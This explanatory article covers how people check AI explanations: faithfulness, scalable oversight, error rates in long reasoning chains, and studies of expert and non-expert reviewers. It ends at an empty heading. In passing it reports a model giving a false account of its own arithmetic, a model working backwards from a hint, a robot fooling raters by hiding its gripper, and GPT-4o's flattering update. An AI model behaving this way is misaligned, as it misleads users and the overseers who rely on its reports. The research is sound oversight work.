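# How people check complex explanations from AI models, and the expertise it takes

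## What is being checked, by whom, and why training depends on it

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually explain their answers to hard questions. An explanation is any text that supports the answer, such as two lines of arithmetic, four pages on a patient's drugs, or a proof in research mathematics. Many current models also write a long step-by-step text before the final answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a plainer name is reasoning text. Some providers show users only a summary of it, which may leave out hesitations and self-corrections (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

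Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the answer. This checker can be a patient, a paid rater who labels outputs for an AI company, a mathematics professor, or another model. Most people are non-experts on most questions, meaning that they have no training in the relevant field. The term does not describe general ability, so an excellent chemist is a non-expert when checking an answer about a lease.

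### Three questions about one explanation

A checker may want to know whether the answer is right, whether the argument for it is valid, or whether the text is a true account of how the model reached the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a case in which these three questions do not all have the same answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The answer is right, and the argument is valid because carrying the 1 also gives 95, but the description is a false account of what happened in the network.

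A valid argument from true premises guarantees a correct answer, but a correct answer can also come from an invalid argument. For example, a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method. So a checker who has only looked up the answer has not yet checked the explanation.

Li and colleagues describe a case in which a model reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program copies more text into a stretch of memory than fits there. The model attributed the overflow to hidden null characters, which would make the program measure the text as shorter than it was. Three OpenAI models acting as a jury unanimously accepted this analysis, even though they had the code, the reasoning text and the reference answer. Human experts rejected it, because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures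 it. Only someone who knows those functions would notice the error, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

The third property is how well the text matches the model's actual computation, which researchers call faithfulness. Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a hard problem with a hint about the answer, and sometimes caught it working backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. Such a derivation looks like any other on the page. Faithfulness matters a great deal to people who read reasoning text for signs of bad intent, but someone checking a proof can mostly ignore it, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

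### How ratings become training

Human judgments affect whether a user trusts an answer, and developers also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process and notes that the scores come from several sources. A program can produce some of them, for instance when a mathematics problem has a known answer or code must pass tests. But a score for the final answer does not assess the argument behind it, and for much of what people ask of a model no scoring program exists, so the score has to start from somebody's opinion.

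The modern method of turning people's opinions into scores dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person without special expertise watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player and picked the better one. From many such choices, the system fitted a reward function, a rule that gives every behaviour a number. The agent then practised using scores from that rule instead of from the person. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), these took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, or under four seconds a choice, while the agent gained about 70 hours of experience. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers shared the work, reported that a person had to review about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

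The fitting step usually rests on a simple assumption about raters. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A and B are equally good except for a flaw in A that raters cannot see, the raters will split evenly and the fitted rewards will be equal, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding the flaw. If the flaw also makes A read more smoothly, so that 60% of raters choose it, then r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training then pushes the model towards the flawed output, even though nobody has lied or been careless.

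In the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters judging from a flat image approved the behavior. Because someone noticed the problem, the researchers could fix it easily by drawing thick lines into the scene to help people estimate depth.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model of ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a small user trial, but some expert testers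 said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. Because several changes were made at once, the case does not show how much of the damage came from the clicks, but it does show that the users whose approval fed the reward liked the result.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies and tests advanced models. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They do not measure this effect, and its strength in present models remains an open question. Their argument is hard to dismiss, though, because it does not assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

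### Scalable oversight and the assumption behind it

If training depends on human judgment, it becomes harder once models do work that their supervisors cannot easily judge. The search for ways that weaker checkers can reliably supervise more capable models is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on the scarcity of human oversight, while in 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as providing accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models, which covers both concerns.

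Most proposed remedies assume that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this is a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described it as the common theme of the ideas for scalable oversight.

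Factorisation is a plain case of a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. On September 19, 2026 Stephen Weis, working with Claude, split the 270-digit number RSA-896 into two factors of 135 digits each. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for thirty years. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, and a computer can multiply them in an instant. Part of the check can be done by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so RSA-896 should end in 391, and it does. Most wrong pairs would fail this test.

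People can also check a factor without knowing or believing how it was found. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted a 130-digit factor of a smaller challenge number, RSA-260. He said almost nothing about his method apart from a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. Anyone could still confirm the factor with a single division, as Hall reported in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*.

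*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a formal version of the assumption. One example is the question of whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables makes a long logical formula true. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, about a trillion for 40 variables. A model that answers "yes" can provide the setting it found as a certificate, which a person can check just by substituting it into the formula. Theoretical work on scalable oversight generally assumes that the questions put to the model have certificates of this kind or a more elaborate kind, in which the claim takes the form of a short game where there is a move such that, whatever the reply, a further move succeeds. A model that answers "no" to the original question is already in a harder position because it has no setting to show.

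Suppose a model advises a doctor to stop a blood thinner in an elderly patient who has kidney disease and has had a stroke, and gives four pages of reasons. Parts of this are easy to check. A pharmacist can look up the doses, and anyone with library access can open the cited trials. Good specialists may disagree about whether the patients in those trials resemble this one, and whether the risk of bleeding outweighs the risk of a second stroke. Noticing that the text has left out a consideration takes nearly as much knowledge as writing the advice. The patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, since one patient may do well on bad advice.

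Bowkis and colleagues would class most of this as fuzzy work, which has no clear criteria, unlike crisp work such as a mathematical proof. People can still do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, without being able to define a bus. Problems arise when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, and expertise does not fully prevent this. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a light-carrying ether for which they had no evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further concern that framing can affect how people interpret truthful evidence, so every sentence in the four pages could be correct and the doctor could still come away with the wrong impression.

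So the assumption seems safe for some questions and for parts of many others, but unproven for judgments that weigh a whole body of evidence.

### What a checking budget can catch

Even when a person could in principle check an explanation, whether anyone does usually depends on time. Given a month, a specialist could read the four pages, every trial behind them and the trials they leave out, but no developer can buy a month of a specialist's time for each training label. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract or a law has cost companies and governments millions, so every passage counts, yet having experts read an entire contract to label one example is prohibitively expensive. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that goes through hundreds of pages of company records and answers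 yes or no for each law the company may have broken. An expert would have to read all those pages to confirm a few one-word answers.

If a developer has ten thousand hours of expert time to check a hundred thousand outputs, each output gets six minutes. In that time, an expert will probably catch a tenfold error in a dose but is unlikely to discover that a trial excluded patients with kidney disease. It is therefore more useful to ask how subtle a flaw a checker will catch for a given amount of effort than to ask whether humans can check a model's work. A developer can pay for more expert time or look for aids that help checkers catch more in the same time. Researchers test such aids in "sandwiching" experiments, where non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

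Time spent checking can also be wasted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. A better procedure lowers the first rate but may raise the second if it is harder to follow.

All this assumes that people could judge a model's reasoning if they put in enough effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their mathematical guarantees apply only where careful human analysis, however long, could have done so. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this condition will always hold, since future systems may argue from concepts that people cannot follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and in the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin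 and colleagues examined, output rose while human review comments per line fell. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may read code without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory uses a scalable-oversight protocol in production.

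## How errors escape notice in a chain of steps

A checker with six minutes for an explanation has to do several kinds of work in that time. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts, which would give 33. The checker has to understand the subtraction and test whether it follows from what came before, which it does. The checker also has to confirm the date, which the model brought in from outside. The date is wrong, because the launch was in 1990. A careful reader who doesn't know the date cannot find this error by rereading the text.

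Someone checking a longer explanation must also notice what it leaves out, such as kidney disease in a patient taking a blood thinner, and work out which later steps depend on a step they doubt. In the telescope example, the wrong launch year makes the answer wrong, but a mistake about the mirror would not affect it.

Chen and colleagues built software that does part of this checking. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and passes inferences to a logic solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Advice that omits the kidney disease could still pass both tests. Before designing the software, the researchers gave nine experienced users a faulty reasoning text to diagnose. Several complained that such texts were long and repetitive, and four said they could not trace premises to conclusions. These findings are self-reports from a small group.

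Before today's language models existed, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues measured what slows readers down. They recruited 600 people for six experiments, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Participants read rules about an imaginary alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Each extra line of rules added between three and four seconds, and each new concept between about five and eight, while repeating a term added only about two. To the researchers' surprise, people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a compound condition than when the rules named the condition and then used the name.

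Accuracy barely changed. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the analysis left out people who failed the practice questions, so the added difficulty showed up mainly as slower answers. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 people and again found that new concepts added the most time and that complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. People did make more mistakes on questions about whether changing a single input would change the verdict.

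The main rule sets in these experiments had at most ten lines, and participants could take as long as they needed. Paid raters often have limited time. A rater with six minutes to check 50 steps has about seven seconds for each.

### What small error rates do to a long chain

If each step of an explanation has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the other steps, then the probability that all n steps are right is 0.99^n. About 60% of 50-step explanations would be entirely right, but only about 0.7% of 500-step explanations. To get 95% of its 50-step explanations entirely right, a model could make an error in only about one step in a thousand.

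Five hundred steps is not an extreme case. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found that even a small open model wrote hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, when set to reason at length about mathematics.

The same calculation applies to the reader's errors. Someone who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will object to at least one step in about 40% of flawless 50-step explanations (1 − 0.99^50).

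Readers probably object to more than 1% of sound steps. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them reasoning texts by GPT-5, averaging about four steps, some of which contained one planted error. Readers reported an error in 7.7% to 20.8% of the correct texts, depending on the format, and identified the faulty step in 52% to 96% of the flawed ones. At four steps per text, this means they wrongly objected to roughly 2% to 6% of sound steps. Even at 2%, a reader would object to something in about 64% of flawless 50-step explanations. This is a rough extrapolation, since readers may become more or less suspicious as they go on.

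### When most rejections are wrong

The chance that a rejected explanation is flawed also depends on how many explanations were flawed to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 explanations are flawed, a reader who catches 60% of the flawed ones and rejects 20% of the sound ones will reject 60 flawed explanations and 180 sound ones, so one rejection in four is correct. Of the 760 explanations the reader accepts, 40, or about 5%, are flawed.

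In general, if a share p of explanations is flawed, and the reader rejects a share d of the flawed ones and a share f of the sound ones, then

P(flawed, given rejection) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If nobody had read the explanations, 10% of those accepted would have been flawed. The reader roughly halved that share but also rejected a fifth of the sound explanations. A hospital might gladly accept that loss. A developer who uses the verdicts as training scores has more reason to worry, because three-quarters of the penalties fall on sound explanations. A more careful second reading of the 240 rejected explanations could recover the sound ones with about a quarter of the work of rereading everything, but it would not catch the 40 flawed explanations that the first reader accepted.

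Rejections become less reliable as models improve. If 99% of explanations are right and the reader's habits stay the same, only 6 of 204 rejections (about 3%) are correct. A reader whose objections nearly always turn out to be wrong may well stop raising them, including the six correct ones.

### How real errors break the independence assumption

The calculations for 50 steps assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Yann LeCun applied the same reasoning to language models in 2023. If each token, a word or piece of a word, has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this reasoning, partly because models do much better when they write several solutions and take the majority answer. It distinguishes idiosyncratic errors, which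 vary between attempts, from systematic errors, which recur because of problems such as gaps in knowledge. Asking a model again may therefore expose a slip in arithmetic, but if the model learned something false about a drug, it will probably repeat it each time.

Errors also cluster within a single text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports tests in which models tracked a changing state. They made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a faulty one. If these two rates held throughout, about 21% of 50-step chains would contain no error, compared with 19% if errors were equally common but independent. Clustering this strong therefore makes little difference to the share of error-free chains.

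Inherited errors are harder for a reader to catch. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which classifies the mistakes that models make on altered versions of familiar puzzles, uses the term "cascading error" for a step that takes an earlier faulty conclusion as its premise. The Hubble subtraction is a cascading error. Everything after the wrong year is consistent with it, so a reader who checks each step only against the one before will approve them all.

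Some errors don't make the final answer wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes how a model's earlier errors can affect its later steps, but it also mentions errors that cancel out. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, too. So 60% is an estimate of the share of chains that are right at every step, and the share that reach the right answer may be higher.

Readers' mistakes may be linked too. If two readers each miss 40% of flawed explanations, and miss them independently, 16% get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second reader catches nothing new. How much a second reader helps therefore depends on whether some errors are hard for nearly everyone to spot.

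### Contradictions, inventions and omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in the United States. They had a model write step-by-step explanations of 400 moral scenarios, each made up of an image and a short text. Each explanation ended in a verdict such as "morally wrong". They left some explanations unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. The error was an omission, which removed a sentence the verdict relied on; a contradiction, which reversed a claim so that it clashed with an earlier one; or a hallucination, which added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text.

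Each participant read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. In half of the explanations, the verdict matched the label the scenario's original annotators had agreed on, and in the other half it was the opposite.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
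| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Averaged over the three error types, readers caught 58% of the flawed explanations and rejected 15.5% of the sound ones, close to the 60% and 20% in the example above. But they missed six in ten omissions. A skilful deletion leaves a text that still reads smoothly, with no contradiction or invented detail for a reader to point to.

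Part of the gap may come from the test itself. People often leave out premises that everyone shares, and a reader who silently fills in an obvious one has arguably done nothing wrong. The phrase "factual or logical error" may also not make people think of missing sentences. When Park and colleagues gave a model the same general question, it found 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it found 79%. It rejected 20% of the clean explanations in both cases. An instruction to look for missing premises raised the share of omissions found to 90%, but the model then rejected half of the clean explanations. The researchers did not try these instructions on people, so it is not known how much a better question would help human readers.

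Asking a model to check the same text repeatedly still left many omissions undetected. In five separate attempts at each text, a model caught every contradiction every time, but it caught omissions in only 28.4% of attempts. If its misses had been independent, it would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once. It caught only 42%, and missed the other 58% on all five attempts.

Readers also objected more often when the verdict went against the label, even to clean explanations, but they were hardly better at telling flawed explanations from clean ones. For contradictions, the gap in objection rates between flawed and clean texts was 51 percentage points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it did not. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. If disagreeing with the verdict made readers readier to object, a flawed argument is most likely to get through when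 the reader already accepts its conclusion.

Confident wording had a smaller effect. Readers detected errors 47.0% of the time when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it included phrases such as "without doubt", but their agreement and trust hardly changed. Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as readers of explanations without one (3.23), while those who noticed the error rated it 1.99.

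Park and colleagues also looked for errors in model explanations that no one had tampered with. When GPT-5.2 judged the explanations, omissions were the most common type of error for all six models compared, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. A separate check of explanations written by GPT-5.2 found an error of any type in only 23%. That is hard to reconcile with the first range, so the ranking of the error types is more believable than the rates.

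### Which earlier step mattered

A checker who has found a doubtful step needs to know which later steps depend on it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify such dependencies in a model's reasoning text. The researchers removed one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people with university degrees sets of four earlier sentences, only one of which had this influence, and asked them to identify it.

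Across 50 such questions about easy school mathematics, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant reached 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time according to the paper's results, or 42% according to its abstract. Scores also depended heavily on which model had written the text, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so other models might well give a different average.

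In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates the problem, writes "let me break this down step by step", and later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing the "step by step" remark changed that later sentence, but removing the restatement did not, presumably because the figure also appears in the question. A reader would naturally name the restatement as the source of the 60 metres.

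The reader who names the restatement has understood the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues tested whether people can infer the model's computation, and a score near chance suggests that someone who finds a faulty sentence cannot tell by reading whether the model would have continued differently without it. The score does not show that people cannot check school mathematics, because the study did not test whether they can judge an argument's validity.

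Du and colleagues measured the importance of steps in another way, by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its solution and counting how often it reached the same final answer. Only about 2% of steps clearly changed that probability by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, two almost identical sentences raised the possibility of an error. The first had no effect, but the second led to the discovery of a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions were poor at picking out such steps, and even after special training they found few of them in solutions that ended correctly.

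The text alone does not reliably show which steps belong to the 98%, so a checker with seven seconds per step can't be sure which to skip and which to study. Skipping the 98% would be risky even if the checker could identify them, because a step can be essential to the argument without affecting the model's chances of reaching the answer, if the model would have reached it anyway.

### Genuine errors in long texts

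Most of these experiments used short texts, and the two that measured how often people catch errors used planted ones. Planting an error lets researchers know exactly where it is. It may also make the error easier to find, because a reversed claim contradicts the sentences around it, whereas a model that makes a genuine mistake usually writes later sentences that agree with it. But if the model builds on a genuine mistake for long enough, it may reach an absurd result that even a hurried reader notices. None of these experiments compared planted and genuine errors directly.

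*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions because it used unaltered reasoning texts. Physicists read 174 of them and marked the first false step in each text where they found one. This took knowledge of the subject and a close reading of the whole text. The first false step may not be the one that most affected the final answer, so a checker with a complete list of false steps would still have to judge which one did.

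For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators read complete records of long runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through many successive actions. They looked for the step at the root of each failure and typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per record, even though they could see how the run had been scored. At 35 minutes each, the 1,343 usable annotations would have taken nearly 800 hours.

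Even with more time, people can disagree about where an error occurred. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that three annotators each examined 110 failed runs on software tasks to find the mistake that caused each failure. In 24 of the runs, no two annotators chose the same step. The published test set leaves out those 24 runs, so a program's score on it measures how well the program finds errors that people could agree on.

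## What expertise a check requires

Extra time helps only a checker who knows what to look for. Suppose a landowner offers to sell Ana his plot for $90,000, and she pays him $500 to keep the offer open until June 30. She mails her acceptance on June 28, it arrives on July 2, and the owner refuses to sell. Ana asks a language model whether she has a contract. The model answers yes, on the grounds that the offer was open until June 30 and an acceptance takes effect when the buyer mails it, so the contract existed two days before the deadline.

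A careful reader with no legal training can check much of this answer and still miss that it is wrong in most American states. The reader can see that the dates agree with the postmark and that the conclusion follows from the premises. They can also look up the rule about posting, which appears in many guides to American contract law as the "mailbox rule". But Ana paid to keep the offer open, so she holds what lawyers call an option. An acceptance under an option normally takes effect only when it arrives, and hers arrived two days late.

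A contract lawyer who catches this has the subject knowledge, here the rule and its exception. The lawyer also needs to notice what is missing. The explanation never mentions the $500, and a student who could recite the exception in an exam might still miss that. The lawyer also needs to know which sources to trust for which place. In 1974 California's supreme court held that a buyer can accept even an option by posting a letter, so a sound textbook could give the wrong answer for a plot in Sacramento.

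Ana's case is in plain English, but other checks, like the one for the buffer overflow described earlier, also require fluency in a notation or programming language.

Finding the flaw in Ana's case takes far more knowledge than confirming it. Someone who hears that options follow a different rule can look up that rule in a few minutes. Without that hint, the reader has no reason to search for "option", because the word appears nowhere in the explanation.

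*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) provides some direct evidence that experts read differently from novices. The researchers recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students who were judging whether short proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas and other surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which the researchers interpret as trying to work out the unstated reason why the second line follows. Eye movements are only indirect evidence of thought, but these results are consistent with the idea that experts look for what a text leaves unsaid.

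### Answering hard questions with the web at hand

In *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues tested how well skilled people answer questions outside their own field. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that would be hard to answer by searching the web. Experts in the relevant subject scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

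These scores measure how well people answer questions, not how well they check answers. But they are relevant to one way of checking, which is to work out the answer independently and compare it with the model's. If a person's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options and are unrelated to the model's mistakes, a non-expert's answer agrees with the model's 34% of the time when the model is right and 22% of the time (0.66/3) when it is wrong. For experts, the figures are 65% and about 12%.

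If the model is right on 80% of such questions, an answer that a non-expert agrees with has an 86% chance of being right, and one that an expert agrees with has a 96% chance. A non-expert who accepted only the answers that matched their own would also reject two-thirds of the right ones. In practice, agreement probably raises the chance by less than this, because some wrong options tempt both people and models.

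The scores don't show whether non-experts would do better with the model's explanation. It might give them the search terms they lacked, or it might lead them to the mailbox rule. The questions were also written to be unusually hard, so the gap between experts and non-experts may be smaller on everyday questions. Leading models have since outscored the experts on the hard questions, so an expert who disagrees with such a model can no longer assume the model is wrong.

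### Explanations with known flaws

To study how people check explanations, researchers need examples in which they already know where the errors are. Collections of these explanations are scarce because it takes experts to make them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents one that covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly defined grammar.

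Two or three experts read each sentence of arguments that models had written about surgery, law and Lojban, and marked any sentence that was illogical, untrue or misleading. The law reviewers were six licensed American attorneys, and the main Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. Even so, on 479 of the 2,383 surgery sentences, one reviewer objected and the other did not. Recchia and colleagues left such sentences out of their tests, so the results cover only undisputed errors.

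The science explanations come from GPQA's most carefully vetted questions. Twenty specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, checked a correct solution to each question and prepared a deceptive one, usually by revising a draft from GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web and use a calculator. They report no human scores on these solutions, so it isn't known how many non-experts would believe the deceptive ones.

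For the medical set, the researchers picked exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and had clinicians answer each question and evaluate the model's explanation. The clinicians could use the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On the 222 questions that the researchers considered reliable, the clinician whose judgments served as the human baseline accepted 92% of the correct explanations, but also 56% of the flawed ones.

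The clinician was right 58% of the time. Someone who rejected all 222 explanations without reading them would have been right 72% of the time, because 160 were flawed.

That comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Most had trained in Britain but the exam was American, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in medical practice. They also did not know at first that the model tended to get these questions wrong. After the researchers told them partway through, one clinician agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' agreement rates, taken together, hardly changed.

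For the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025. The table shows the share of flawed passages in which a checker named the flaw recorded in the experts' reference notes.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
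| Law | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Programming, argument with a wrong verdict | 77% | 60% |
| Programming, right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Science (GPQA) | 69% | no score |
| Mathematics | 87% | no score |

In most rows, the human figure comes from a single expert, but for surgery it comes from a majority vote of three clinicians. A Claude model was used to judge whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, and some low scores may only mean that two people described a flaw differently. With those reservations, the best models of 2025 matched or beat a single expert in most of these fields, and stronger models have since replaced them.

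Both people and models did worst on arguments that gave the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with moral scenarios, readers objected less often when the verdict matched the accepted one.

Deciding that a solution is wrong also turned out to be easier than identifying the error. In the first round of tests, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but found the first error in only 41%, so it rejected at least a third of them without finding that error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones. People also reject flawed work without a sound reason. Weber (2008) describes a study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of those six had a sound reason.

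On the medical set, the open model Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 5% of the flawed explanations, OpenAI's o3-mini in 66% and o3 in 80%. These differences let researchers try out experiments inexpensively before running them with people. Llama can stand in for the non-expert and o3-mini for the more capable model under supervision, and researchers can use the experts' notes to judge which was right. Since the notes describe each flaw, researchers can also check whether an aid helps Llama find the real flaw or only makes it more likely to report one.

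Such a rehearsal provides limited evidence because a weak model may fail in different ways from a human non-expert. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the errors in their study, many of them planted, may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

### How much expert reviewers miss

Experts overlook errors in human work as well. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published an experiment with reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. They put nine major errors and five minor ones into each of three papers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper and found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

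That is about three in ten, and haste probably doesn't explain it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a training trial at the same journal spent nearly two hours on a manuscript. Some reviewers may have sensibly stopped early, since one who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without looking for the other seven. But *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study with a similar result, in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

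A short course does not seem to make people better at reviewing papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, feedback and mentoring made no difference to the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. Longer education may matter more. According to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. A heart specialist may know the drug in a trial well and still miss a fault in how the researchers assigned patients to groups. A checker therefore needs expertise in the kind of error at issue, and one explanation can contain several kinds.

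Even mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a short proof is valid, although some education researchers had claimed that they show "remarkably uniform agreement" on the question. Inglis and Alcock report that when Weber gave eight mathematicians four short proofs, all eight agreed on two of them, one dissented on a third, and two dissented on the fourth. Inglis and Alcock's own participants also disagreed about some short proofs. In a larger follow-up, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus, and opinion was again substantially divided.

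Some of this disagreement probably came from different views of how much a proof may leave unsaid, rather than from missed errors, since applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the calculus argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a specific gap.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found strong consensus on the ordinary ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that the study found more than 98% agreement on three of the arguments, while 62% of the mathematicians accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% one that relied on a picture.

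Mathematicians are therefore much more reliable on ordinary proofs than medical reviewers are on papers with planted errors. Those proofs were short, though, and a research proof can run to a hundred pages. Mathematicians do not rely on a single reading to check a proof that long. Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematicians check papers before publication, writes that results gain acceptance if they hold up over time and other mathematicians use them.

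### Hiring help that one cannot judge

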